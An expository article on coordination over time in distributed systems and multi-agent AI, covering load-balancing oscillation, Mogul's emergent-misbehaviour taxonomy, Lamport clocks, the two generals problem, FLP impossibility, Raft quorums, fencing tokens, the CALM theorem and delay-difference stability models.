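# Coordination over Time in Distributed Systems and Multi-Agent AI

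## What coordination over time means

A distributed system is a set of computers, programs or machines that run at the same time, share no memory or exact clock, and coordinate by sending messages. Each part is called a node. Examples include the routers that carry Internet traffic, a bank's payment system and a fleet of warehouse robots. An agent is a node that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. In an AI agent, a language model or another AI system makes those choices. Because messages take time to arrive, nodes often act on stale information, which was true when another node sent it but may since have become false.

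Coordination over time means keeping the actions of many parts compatible while conditions, information and the parts themselves change. It differs from consensus, a narrower task in which all working nodes agree on one value and never revoke it. Five database servers that must pick a leader need consensus. Suppose they choose server 3 at noon. By ten past, traffic has tripled, server 3 has become very slow and two new servers have joined, so the noon agreement still stands but no longer helps. The servers can hold another round, as real systems do, but they need a way to decide when to hold it, which measurements to use and how large a change to make, and all of those decisions depend on reports that arrive late. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction, in which consensus gives agents a consistent shared state, while coordination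 extends to dividing up tasks, communicating, learning and adapting.

Computer scientists sort the requirements on such systems into safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing bad happens, for example that two servers never act as leader at once. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets an answer. A system that does nothing would be safe, so designers need to require liveness too. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, divides an agent's goals similarly. A car must respect an invariant goal, such as avoiding collisions, at every moment, but it can set aside a transient goal, such as parking, after completing it.

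Another property is stability, which means that the system returns to normal operation after a disturbance. A designer could write "the load evens out and stays even" as a liveness requirement, but it isn't usually included. A service can therefore meet the usual requirements, losing no requests and eventually answering every one, yet still swing between overload and idleness all day.

### A hundred agents and two servers

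Suppose 100 agents each send their work to server A or server B. Every minute, a monitor publishes the two loads, and every agent picks the server with the smaller load. At the start, A has 60 agents and B has 40, so all 100 agents choose B. A minute later, the monitor reports that A is empty, and they all switch to A. The agents keep switching back and forth for as long as they follow this rule, and the gap between the servers is 100 agents, five times the original gap of 20.

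The problem comes from the feedback loop, a cycle in which an action changes the conditions that later actions respond to. Sixty agents left A when it had only ten too many, so the gain, which is the strength of the response to an error of a given size, is far too high. The monitor's report was accurate when it was sent, and any one agent moving alone would have improved the split to 59/41. Consensus would not help, because the agents already have the same goal of an even split and agree unanimously every minute.

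Agents can reduce an imbalance between two servers by moving at random. Suppose server A has 60 agents and server B has 40. If each agent on A moves with probability 10/60, ten move on average, giving an expected split of 50/50. The standard deviation is about 2.9, so the first round typically ends within three agents of an even split. The agents then repeat the rule with the new numbers, using a probability of 3/53 if the split is 53/47. They need the actual loads to calculate this probability; knowing which server is emptier isn't enough. They also need updated loads before each round. If they act twice on the same 60/40 figures, the expected load on A drops to about 42, leaving B overloaded instead. The mathematics of delay describes this effect exactly.

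The agents' random choices must also be independent. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) addresses this requirement. When N agents share a resource with room for C of them, and each independently uses it with probability C/N, overloads occur at a predictable rate. Agents that reason alike from the same shared history make correlated choices, so total demand varies more. Even weak correlation has a large effect. Among 100 agents, a correlation of 0.1 between each pair multiplies the variance of total demand by about 11. Such correlation could easily arise among 100 copies of one language model that all read the same load report.

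Researchers met the problem long before language models. *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations* (Lesser and Corkill, 2014) describes 1979 work by Brooks and Lesser on traffic lights that adjusted to their neighbours over repeated cycles. Brooks and Lesser called the difficulty "simultaneous-update uncertainty" and reduced it by limiting the size of each change, giving some neighbours' information priority over others', and varying how often a light updated. A later group found that agents searching jointly for a solution sometimes did better when they deliberately delayed their messages.

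A system can also suffer lock-in, which means it stays in a bad configuration although a better one is available and the original cause is gone. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800, and every client that waits more than a second gives up on its request and resends it once. The server crashes and restarts half a minute later. By then it has a backlog, so answers come late, clients resend, and 1,600 requests arrive each second. The server also works through old requests whose senders have already given up. It could handle the normal load, but the resent requests keep it overloaded, which makes clients keep resending until an operator turns some away. Engineers call this kind of lock-in, which the system's own activity sustains, a metastable failure.

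### Mogul's classification

Jeffrey Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006) calls failures of this kind emergent misbehaviour, meaning unwanted behaviour of a whole system that is hard to predict from the behaviour of its components. Its examples range from network protocols to the Millennium Footbridge in London, where pedestrians who adjusted their steps to a slight sway fell into step with one another and made the sway worse. The paper's classification has six forms, and the right-hand column applies each to the two servers.

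| Form | What happens | With two servers |
|---|---|---|
| Thrashing | Switching between tasks uses up the capacity meant for the tasks | Agents move their data between A and B so often that they do little work |
| Unwanted synchronisation | Parts that should act independently fall into step | All 100 agents send their requests in the same second of every minute |
| Oscillation | A feedback loop drives the system back and forth between states | 0/100, 100/0, 0/100 |
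| Deadlock | Parts wait for one another in a circle and none can proceed | One agent holds the last slot on A and waits for B; another holds the last slot on B and waits for A |
| Livelock | Parts keep reacting to one another and make no progress | Two agents collide, both withdraw, both retry at once and collide again |
| Phase change | The behaviour of the whole changes sharply at a threshold | A server keeps up with 70 agents; the 71st makes its queue grow without end |

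Deadlock, livelock and oscillation are the easiest to confuse. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on warehouse robots, distinguishes them by whether the robots can act and whether a pattern recurs. Deadlocked robots cannot act, while robots in a livelock keep acting without making progress. Oscillation requires a recurring pattern. For example, a controller breaks one deadlock by reversing who waits for whom, which creates a second deadlock, and breaking that one restores the first. One incident can also take several forms at once. The two-server swing is an oscillation that depends on synchronised choices, and it is also thrashing if moving has a high overhead.

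The terms are also used outside software. Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, a study for the UK's National Infrastructure Commission, apply four of them (synchronisation, oscillation, deadlock and livelock) to power, water, transport and communications. One of their examples of unwanted synchronisation followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, when news of shortages at Heathrow airport sent drivers to petrol stations all at once.

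Not everyone accepts that this is a distinct category. Gomez (2009), in a student review of Mogul's paper for a Brown University course (*11/3 Reviews*), objected that ants and drivers act without a view of the whole, but software has an architect who generally has one, and that an architect who fails to predict the result has simply built a buggy system. John Rushby, in the SRI International talk *On Emergent Misbehavior*, was nearly as sceptical. He suspected "more glitter than substance" in the word emergence and traced all the causes to ignorance of requirements, behaviours or interactions. He also observed that Mogul's computing examples mostly concern lost performance and fairness, and seldom outright failure. These objections weaken the case for a special term, but they do much less to resolve the practical problem, because the ignorance is hard to remove, and Rushby himself concluded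 that widespread emergent misbehaviour "seems inevitable".

### Whether it is the hardest design problem

The claim that coordination over time is often the hardest problem in designing a system of many parts is stronger than the wording usually found in print. Lesser and Corkill place coordination "at the heart of the multi-agent field since its inception". *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* calls it the "central challenge" of both distributed and multi-agent systems, at least where agents have partial, noisy or adversarial views. *Architecting AgentOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, says the "primary challenge" shifts from individual reasoning to collective coherence once several instances share a task. The survey *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025) lists communication and coordination as "a fundamental challenge".

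Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, wrote in *Some risks of coordinating only sometimes* that systems which coordinate only sometimes have dangerous emergent behaviours. This is plausible because, if nodes begin to coordinate only when something goes wrong, the extra messages come at the worst moment and exercise code that ordinary traffic rarely uses. Still, "central", "primary" and "fundamental" express judgements rather than rankings, so the claim depends on the reasons given for it.

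One reason is that no node can see the whole system; each has only its own state and late reports about the others. *Architecting AgentOS* measures the resulting error as "cognitive drift", which is roughly the gap between an agent's picture of its environment and the true shared state, added up over time. (This total can never fall, even when an agent has just caught up, so it reflects past error more than present error.) The effects of such error are harder to determine. Lesser and Corkill knew of no formal theory of how out-of-date information affects a coordination strategy, and they blamed the difficulty on the way one agent's mistake can spread through the network. Systems can also influence each other without sending messages. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues describe hidden channels, in which one system alters the physical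 environment and another reacts to the change, though neither the first system's operators nor the designers allowed for the link.

Parts that each work correctly can also fail when combined. LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a tree-shaped network in which the root node receives any message addressed to everyone and sends it back down all the branches. Someone disconnects a cable, and a broadcast message reflects off the loose end as an electrical signal and returns looking like a new message on its way up. The nearest node forwards it to the root, which sends it down again, and the cycle repeats as fast as the network can carry it. Someone checking only the physics of the cable or only the network's broadcast rules would find no fault. Rushby describes the general pattern, in which engineers verify that A and B together have property P, and that A and C together have property Q, yet P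 fails when all three run because C affects A and B in a way nobody considered. Even self-stabilisation, the ability of a system to return to correct behaviour from any starting state without outside help, is not necessarily preserved when systems are combined. According to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), metastable failures arise when designers combine systems that are each self-stabilising.

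Testing catches few of these failures because tests are short and the failures need time and load to appear. If a bad interaction occurs on average once in a million node-hours, ten nodes tested for a week have about one chance in 600 of showing it, while a fleet of 10,000 nodes reaches a million node-hours in just over four days. Checking every case by computer does not solve the problem because, as *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025) explains, the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of processes. Ten processes with ten states each already have ten billion joint states. Faults that do occur may also be hard to detect. Killian, Nagaraj and colleagues found in *Finding Latent Performance Bugs in Systems Implementations* that recovery mechanisms mask serious design errors, which then look like slowness and typically go unnoticed.

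Recovery adds load, as the resending clients did. Replacing a failed storage node means copying its data from the surviving nodes while they also serve its users. Recovery may also depend on the thing that failed. Carhart and colleagues report that during Superstorm Sandy in 2012, power cuts made it harder to pump out flood water, and fuel shortages then delayed the vehicles needed to restore power.

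Specification, the work of stating what a system must do, is another strong candidate for the hardest problem. Rushby describes designers who verify every property on their list and then see the system fail on one that nobody had thought to list. The two-server swing is a similar case, since a requirement that the split between the servers settle would have shown that the rule was faulty.

In a partial failure, some nodes crash or slow down while the rest carry on, and the rest often cannot distinguish a dead node from a slow one. Sifakis counts unreliable components among the main challenges for autonomous systems. He adds that current protocols for connecting AI agents do not settle what agents should communicate or how to make their interactions reliable. Coordination can also fail without a broken component. In the 2019 disruption around London's Victoria and London Bridge stations, backup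 systems did not engage, yet Carhart and colleagues found that every component had operated as its designers intended.

Conflicting incentives matter most where agents have different owners. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents negotiate licences for creators. Each agent pushes for maximum short-term revenue, and they end up making and refusing offers endlessly, even though a deal would benefit everyone.

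The two-server example goes wrong even though it has a clear aim, no crashed part and no conflict of interest, so coordination over time is a difficulty in its own right. The example does not show that it is the main difficulty. Incentives may well be the harder problem between rival companies' agents, though conflicting incentives hardly arise inside one firm's data centre. Lesser and Corkill also supply counterevidence. In their summary of past experiments, simple strategies work well when the task load is very high or very low, and most of the wrong coordination decisions that agents make cause no severe harm. Elaborate coordination helps at loads in between. The qualifier "often" in the claim is therefore important.

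The kinds of evidence that bear on the claim have different strengths and limits. A proof can establish that no design achieves some goal, or that a particular design always does, but only under its stated assumptions about delays and failures. Mathematical models identify mechanisms that are sufficient to cause a swing or a lock-in, but not how often either happens. Incident records at least establish that a failure happened at full scale. They are written with hindsight, though, and Carhart and colleagues warn that the need for a simple narrative makes a surprising event look predictable and favours triggers over underlying mechanisms. Engineering practice shows which safeguards operators think are worth paying for, but seldom includes a comparison with systems that lack them. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, usually with few agents and short runs. Field reports cover agents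 working with real money or real users, but under uncontrolled conditions.

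## What proofs say about agreement under delay and failure

Before nodes can agree on what to do next, they need some agreement on what has happened and in what order. The main proofs in this field show that, under specific assumptions about clocks, messages and crashes, no design can provide a particular guarantee.

### Ordering events without a shared clock

Time-of-day timestamps are an unreliable way to order events because computer clocks drift apart, and according to Rutgers University's *Logical clocks*, many events in a large system are likely to have the same timestamp anyway. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, used messages to order events instead. Event a happened before event b if both took place at the same node and a came first, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from a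 to b. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, which means neither could have influenced the other.

Three servers, P, Q and R, each keep a copy of a limit on the number of users. P changes the limit to 50 and sends the change to Q. After receiving it, Q changes the limit to 60. R, which has received nothing from either server, changes it to 40. P's change happened before Q's, but R's is concurrent with both. So 60 replaces 50, but whether 60 or 40 is the latest limit can't be determined from the messages.

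Lamport's logical clocks let all nodes settle such cases the same way. Each node keeps a counter, raises it between events, and attaches the count to every message. A node that receives a message moves its counter past the attached number. P's change gets the number 1 and its message gets 2, so the receipt at Q gets 3 and Q's change gets 4. R's change gets 1. If the nodes sort the changes by number and break ties alphabetically, the order is 50, 40, 60, and the latest limit is 60. If R had handled five unrelated events earlier, its change would have received the number 6, and the latest limit would be 40. Both orders are consistent with every message, so "the latest" has no meaning until the nodes agree on an order, and that order is partly arbitrary.

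Even an arbitrary order is useful, because nodes that start in the same state and carry out the same commands in the same order keep identical copies. In a later note on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport called this a way to implement any distributed system and remarked that he had rarely met a reader who noticed it in the paper.

The paper's example is a resource that only one node may use at a time, with requests served in the order they are made. A central scheduler that serves requests as they arrive can break this order. Node P can send its request and then a message to node Q that prompts Q to send a request too, and Q's request may reach the scheduler first. In Lamport's solution, a node sends its numbered request to all the others. It takes the resource once its request has the lowest number it knows of and it has received a message with a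 higher number from every other node. If messages between two nodes arrive in the order they were sent, no earlier request can still be in transit at that point.

Logical clocks do not account for influence that travels outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The second request can get the lower timestamp because the system has no record of the call. Physical clocks prevent this if they differ by less than the shortest time information takes to travel between them. Lamport also proved a limit on how far apart clocks drift when nodes correct them by exchanging messages. For two directly connected nodes, the limit is roughly 2κτ + ξ, where κ is the error in a clock's rate, τ is the time between messages and ξ is the unpredictable part of the message delay. With an error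 of one part in a million, a message every minute and 5 milliseconds of unpredictable delay, the clocks stay within about 5.1 milliseconds of each other. This is close enough to order requests linked by a telephone call, but too coarse for two servers in one building that exchange messages in under a millisecond.

### Two generals and common knowledge

Agreeing on a future action is harder, even for two nodes that never crash. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse a puzzle they credit to Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

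General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". It arrives, but A does not know that, so A will not attack yet. B understands this and sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B does not know that it arrived, and A would not attack without it, so B will not attack either. A then has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and is left with the same doubt.

No number of messages can guarantee that the two generals attack together if any message may be lost. Suppose a plan works with five delivered messages but no fewer. The sender of the fifth attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must attack together or not at all, the receiver has to attack even if the fifth message never comes. Four messages are therefore enough, which contradicts the assumption that the plan needs five. The same argument rules out every other number down to one,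 and with no messages general B has never heard of the attack.

Halpern and Moses explain the result through levels of knowledge. At the first level, everyone knows a fact. At the second, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if it is known at every level. They prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, the attack is common knowledge, but that each delivered message adds at most one level. More generally, they prove that in any system where messages may fail to arrive, a fact can be common knowledge only if it would have been common knowledge had no messages arrived.

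A global clock is a partial exception. If all nodes can see it, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, so generals who agreed on the hour before they separated could attack together. Engineers can coordinate nodes by timetable in the same way, but the timetable cannot reflect anything that happens after the nodes agree on it, such as a tripling of traffic.

The theorem concerns certainty, which most systems can do without. If A sends five messengers, each with an independent 0.9 probability of getting through, and then attacks regardless, the chance that A attacks alone is 1 in 100,000. Designers can also ask for less than simultaneous action. Gonczarowski (2012), in *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System*, illustrates this with a storage company with two servers. At first, one is a backup that must never get ahead of the main server. A single message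 per change is enough to ensure this. Later both go live, and the company wants every change to appear on both at the same instant. That is unachievable under realistic conditions, so it settles for a gap of at most 100 milliseconds. Even this requires the network to guarantee a maximum delivery time, and it slows both servers down. If a message can take up to 250 milliseconds, for instance, the first server has to wait 150 milliseconds after notifying the second of a change before making the change itself.

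### Agreement when one node may crash

The generals' difficulty is that messages get lost, but crashes cause a similar problem even on a reliable network. In Lamport's scheme for sharing a resource, every node waits to hear from every other, so one crash halts them all. He pointed out that without physical time, there is no way to distinguish a failed node from one that has only paused.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no protocol can completely remove the risk of waiting for ever. In their model, each node starts with the value 0 or 1, and the nodes must reach consensus on one of them. Both values must be possible outcomes, which rules out a protocol that always chooses 0. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but delivery can take any length of time. Nodes follow deterministic rules,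 have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect a crash. At most one node crashes. Under these assumptions, no protocol can guarantee that even one node ever decides.

The proof depends on bivalent states, from which either outcome is still possible. The first step is to show that some starting state is bivalent. Suppose three nodes always decide 0 when their starting values are 000 and always decide 1 when they are 111. Changing one value at a time gives the sequence 000, 001, 011, 111. If every starting state had a fixed outcome, the outcome would have to change somewhere along this sequence, say between 001 and 011, which differ only in the middle node's value. If the middle node crashes before it sends anything, the other two cannot tell these states apart and must decide the same way in both. So at least one of those two states is bivalent.

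The next step is to show that the state can stay bivalent forever. Fischer and colleagues prove that the network can always deliver a waiting message m, perhaps after some other messages, and leave both outcomes open. If it could not, there would be a point at which delivering m immediately fixes the outcome as 0, while delivering some other message first and then m fixes it as 1. If the two messages go to different nodes, each delivery affects only the node that receives it. Both orders then produce the same state, so the outcome would have to be both 0 and 1, which is impossible. If the messages go to the same node, that node might stop responding at that point, and the others would have to decide without it. Their decision would contradict one of the two fixed outcomes when the node resumed and received its messages.

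Repeating this step produces a run in which the network delivers every message, every node keeps working, and no node ever decides. Such a run is possible because a node might crash, so the nodes cannot simply wait for one another.

Under the theorem, a protocol can still guarantee that nodes never disagree, but it cannot also guarantee that they finish. The endless run requires a very unlucky schedule of message deliveries, and the theorem does not establish how likely that is. Fischer and colleagues warned against concluding that the problem is insoluble in practice, and suggested more realistic timing assumptions or a weaker requirement, such as termination with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of nodes are alive at the start and none crashes later, so the impossibility comes from crashes during the protocol. They concluded that every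 asynchronous protocol for jointly committing or cancelling a database transaction has a "window of vulnerability", during which one slow node can hold up the whole system indefinitely.

### How working systems get round the limits

One way to make agreement possible is to assume partial synchrony, which means that message delays have an upper limit, but nodes do not know it or it holds only after some unknown moment. Nodes can then use timeouts. A node that waits 100 milliseconds for a reply, then 200, then 400, will eventually wait longer than the limit. A timeout that is too short may cause an unnecessary change of leader, but a well-designed protocol never relies on timeouts to prevent contradictory decisions. The system may therefore make no progress while the network is erratic, but it will not contradict its earlier decisions.

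Randomised methods drop the assumption that nodes follow fixed rules. In Michael Ben-Or's 1983 method, the nodes vote in rounds, and a node that sees no clear lead for either value tosses a coin to choose its next vote. With five nodes, the chance that all of them end a round with the same value is at least 1 in 16, and once they do, they can decide. Whatever the schedule of message deliveries, the chance that the first 100 rounds all fail is below 2 in 1,000, and the chance that every round so far has failed shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

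Paxos, devised by Lamport, and Raft, a later protocol designed to be easier to understand, combine timeouts with majority quorums. A quorum is a set of nodes large enough to make a decision. Among five nodes A, B, C, D and E, any three form a majority, and any two majorities share a node because three plus three is more than five. Suppose A is the leader, and A, B and C store a command as entry 7 in their logs. The entry is final because a majority has stored it. Then A crashes, and D, which never received entry 7, asks for votes to become the new leader. D needs three votes, so at least one must come from A, B or C. But A is down, and Raft doesn't let B or C vote for a candidate whose log is behind their own, so D gets at most two votes, its own and E's. Only B or C can win, so the new leader will have entry 7. Paxos also relies on this overlap, but there the shared node reports the value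 it has already accepted, and the new proposer has to adopt it.

Quorums make agreement fairly fast in good conditions. If replies from the other four nodes take 2, 10, 80 and 150 milliseconds, the leader can finalise an entry after 10 milliseconds, when it has its own copy and two replies. But if the fastest of the four crashes, every entry takes 80 milliseconds. If A and B lose their connection to the other three nodes, they cannot finalise anything until it returns, even if both machines are healthy.

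Something like the endless run in the impossibility proof can also happen in practice, when several candidates stand for election at once, split the votes, time out together and stand again. Raft makes this livelock unlikely by giving each node a random timeout, so that one candidate usually starts well before the rest.

### Leases and fencing tokens

Electing a new leader does not stop the old one from acting. The same problem arises whenever a system grants an exclusive right, such as permission to write to a file. If the right never expired, a crashed holder would keep it forever, so designers use leases, which expire unless the holder renews them. A shorter lease frees the right sooner after a crash, but it also expires more often when the holder is just slow.

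A lease alone does not prevent one client from overwriting another's work. Suppose client 1 receives a ten-second lease on a file at 12:00:00. At 12:00:09 it checks that the lease is still valid and prepares to write, but then its program pauses for 20 seconds, perhaps because the machine is reclaiming memory. The lease expires, and at 12:00:11 client 2 gets a new one and starts writing. At 12:00:29 client 1 resumes where it left off, after the check, so it sends its write and overwrites client 2's work. A second check would make this less likely but could not rule it out, because the client could pause after that check too, or the network could delay the write.

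A fencing token lets a storage server reject a late write from a client whose lease has expired. The service that grants leases attaches a higher number to each new one. In this case, client 1 has token 7 and client 2, which got the lease later, has token 8. Every write includes its token, and the storage server records the highest it has received. If client 1's write arrives after client 2's, the server rejects it because 7 is lower than 8. The server needs no clock for this and does not have to determine whether client 1 crashed or paused. The tokens act as a logical clock, in an order that all the clients share.

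The method works only where the resource checks the tokens. An email system that ignores them will still send an outdated holder's message. In the 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, a delayed program likewise applied an outdated plan.

### Tasks that need no agreement

Some tasks need no coordination. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains a theorem that identifies them. The CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", holds that a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. A program is monotonic if new facts never force it to withdraw a conclusion. Formally, if the set of inputs S is contained in T, then the output for S is contained in the output for T. Results are consistent here if they do not depend on the order in which messages arrive. Coordination has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this subject,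 covering only the waiting and messaging that nodes need to establish that they have heard everything relevant.

A machine can detect a deadlock in a database without checking with every other machine. Suppose one machine has a record that transaction 1 is waiting for transaction 3, and another has a record that 3 is waiting for 1. Once either machine has both records, it can report the deadlock, because nothing it receives from a third machine will change that result. Garbage collection, which deletes data that nothing refers to any more, does require checking with all the other machines. Even if a machine has no record of a reference to an object, a machine it has not heard from may have one.

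The deadlock example assumes that facts only accumulate. If transactions can give up waiting, an old report of a wait may combine with a new one to show a cycle that never existed. Load reports fit the assumption even less well. Each one replaces the last, so a node that concludes server B is less loaded may have to withdraw that conclusion when the next report arrives.

Designers can sometimes rewrite a task so that more of it becomes monotonic. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe Amazon's shopping cart, which is copied across several servers. The servers can handle deletions without withdrawing any facts by keeping a growing list of additions and a growing list of deletions, which they can merge in any order. Checkout still needs coordination, because an addition that arrives late would be left out of the order. In a later design, the customer's browser sends the checkout request with a list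 of all the updates that came before it, so that each server knows what to wait for. Hellerstein and Alvaro cite findings that leading multiprocessor data stores can spend 90% of their time waiting for coordination, and that a store built to avoid coordination ran more than 100 times faster.

Whether the "only if" half of the theorem holds depends on the setting. *Keeping CALM* relies on a proof for networks of database queries without timing guarantees. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) gives a counterexample for nodes that work in synchronised rounds, presumably because the end of a round already signals to every node that no more input is coming. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) proves a version in a general model of distributed computing. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the result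 to tasks with several acceptable outputs, such as choosing a leader.

Hellerstein also works out where coordination belongs in tasks that need it. In one example, three voters choose between two candidates. Two matching votes settle the result, so a node can announce the winner without waiting for the third. But a node can't make a final announcement that nobody has won until the polls are closed, because a late ballot could overturn it. Closing the polls is irrevocable, and coordination has to enforce it. In a replicated database, all such steps happen in the consensus log, so further coordination among the copies is unnecessary.

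He uses the same framework to derive the CAP theorem, which concerns the choice between consistency and availability when a network splits. Both sides can keep working consistently only if the results they announce during the split can still be extended to a common result. This is possible for a shopping cart, since items added on each side can be combined later, but not when each side has announced a different leader.

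### Agreement without stability

These proofs show why reaching agreement takes time or reduces availability. They put no limits on how the agreed values change from one decision to the next.

Suppose five controllers direct the 100 agents from the two-server example and record every order in a Raft log. If they always send all the agents to the emptier server, the load swings exactly as far as before, even though a majority has accepted every entry and all five logs are identical. A fencing token would not help, because an order from the current leader has the highest token however old its load figures are. Consensus can even make the problem slightly worse, because if an election holds up the log for several seconds, the next order may use load figures from before the delay.

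The proofs also assume that nodes follow their protocol exactly, which is doubtful for language models that try to reach agreement in conversation. Stability doesn't always require agreement, since the agents that moved at random in the earlier example reached it without voting on anything.

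## Mathematical models of oscillation

Whether a system of many parts settles or swings depends largely on how strongly the parts correct an error and how old their information is when they do. The simplest model with both ingredients follows a single error x, such as the number of agents above 50 on server A:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

At each step, the agents subtract from the error a fraction k of its value d steps earlier, where k is the gain and d is the delay. The table shows three runs with a gain of 0.8. Each run starts with an error that has been constant at 10 for at least d steps.

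| Step | No delay | Delay of 1 | Delay of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | −14 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −15.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −10.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.2 |

With no delay, the error shrinks by 80% at every step. With a delay of one step, the agents remove 8 twice, because the second time the report still shows the original error of 10. The error overshoots to −6 and swings several times before it fades. With a delay of two steps, the agents make the same correction three times, and each swing is larger than the last. By step 13 the error is −32. With only 100 agents, the swings would stop growing once they involved every agent, and would then continue at that size.

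The rule settles from any starting point if and only if k lies between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, credits this result to Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976) and to a 1994 paper by Kuruklis. The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-step delay, about 0.62 with two steps and about 0.15 with ten. A gain of 0.8 is therefore below the limit in the first two runs and above it in the third.

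To derive the limit, we can try solutions of the form x(t) = λ^t. Substituting this into the rule gives λ^(d+1) − λ^d + k = 0, which has d+1 solutions. Some are complex numbers, which correspond to swings. Any run is a combination of these solutions, so the error fades only if every λ has an absolute value below 1. This holds when k is small and positive. As k rises, the first pair reaches an absolute value of 1 at k = 2sin(π/(4d+2)), which equals the cosine above. At that gain, the error repeats every 4d+2 steps without growing or shrinking.

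In a swing of that length, a report that is d steps old is nearly a quarter of a cycle out of date. When the actual error passes through zero, the report still shows an error near its peak, so the agents push hardest when no correction is needed. For long delays, the limit on how strongly agents can respond is close to π/(2d+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves it.

A gain just inside the limit is not much use in practice. With a delay of one step and a gain of 0.99, the swings take about 140 steps to shrink by half. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) gives a stricter bound, d^d/(d+1)^(d+1), below which the error can fade without swinging. The bound is 0.25 for a delay of one step and about 0.15 for two. The bound also applies when gains and delays vary from step to step, as real ones do, provided that they stay within their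 limits and the gain doesn't shrink toward zero.

Corrections that are partly misdirected also lower the limit. Matsunaga extends the condition to two linked errors, where correcting one also changes the other. If we plot the two errors as the coordinates of a point, the agents push the point at an angle θ away from the direct line to zero, and the limit becomes 2cos((dπ+|θ|)/(2d+1)). With a delay of one step, an angle of 30 degrees reduces the largest safe gain from 1 to about 0.68.

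### The Huberman-Hogg model

The rule above treats the agents as one mass with a fixed response. In 1988 and 1989 Bernardo Huberman, Tad Hogg and Jeffrey Kephart studied what they called computational ecosystems, in which many programs independently choose among shared resources. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the equation for two resources:

df/dt = −α(f − ρ), where ρ = ½[1 + erf((G₁ − G₂)/2σ)]

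Here f is the fraction of agents using resource 1, and α is the average rate at which each agent reconsiders its choice. An agent that reconsiders picks resource 1 with probability ρ, so f drifts towards ρ. G₁ and G₂ are the payoffs of the two resources, which depend on how many agents use each. Agents perceive each payoff with a random error of standard deviation σ. The error function, erf, converts the gap between the payoffs into the probability ρ. Equal payoffs give ρ = 0.5, and a gap much larger than σ makes ρ nearly 0 or 1. With a delay τ, the payoffs depend on f at time t−τ instead of the current f.

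In Youssefmir and Huberman's example, resource 1 pays 4 + 7f − 5.333f², where f is the fraction of agents using it, and resource 2, used by the rest, pays 7 − 3(1 − f). Resource 1's payoff rises as more agents use it, then falls when it becomes too crowded. The two payoffs are equal when 75% of the agents use resource 1, and the average payoff is also highest there, at 6.25.

Whether the agents stay near a stable mix depends on the slope of ρ. Let s be how much ρ falls per unit rise in f at the equilibrium. If s is below 1, small disturbances fade however long the delay is. If s is above 1, they fade only if the delay is shorter than arccos(−1/s)/(α√(s²−1)). For the example, with agents who reconsider once per unit of time on average, the limits are as follows.

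| Uncertainty σ | Share on resource 1 at equilibrium | Average payoff | Longest delay that still settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 6.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 6.23 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 62% | 6.13 | no limit |

Sharper perception gives the agents a higher gain, meaning they respond more strongly to a small difference in payoff. Raising σ from 0.1 to 1 reduces their payoff by about 2% and removes the danger from delay, at least for small disturbances.

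Past the limit, the shape of the payoffs determines the kind of oscillation. The easiest case to analyse is a delay much longer than the time between an agent's decisions. f then has time to reach ρ before the agents' information changes, so each round depends only on the one before. If the advantage of resource 1 always falls as more agents use it, a high share in one round leads to a low share in the next, and vice versa. The system therefore either settles or alternates between two values, as the two servers did.

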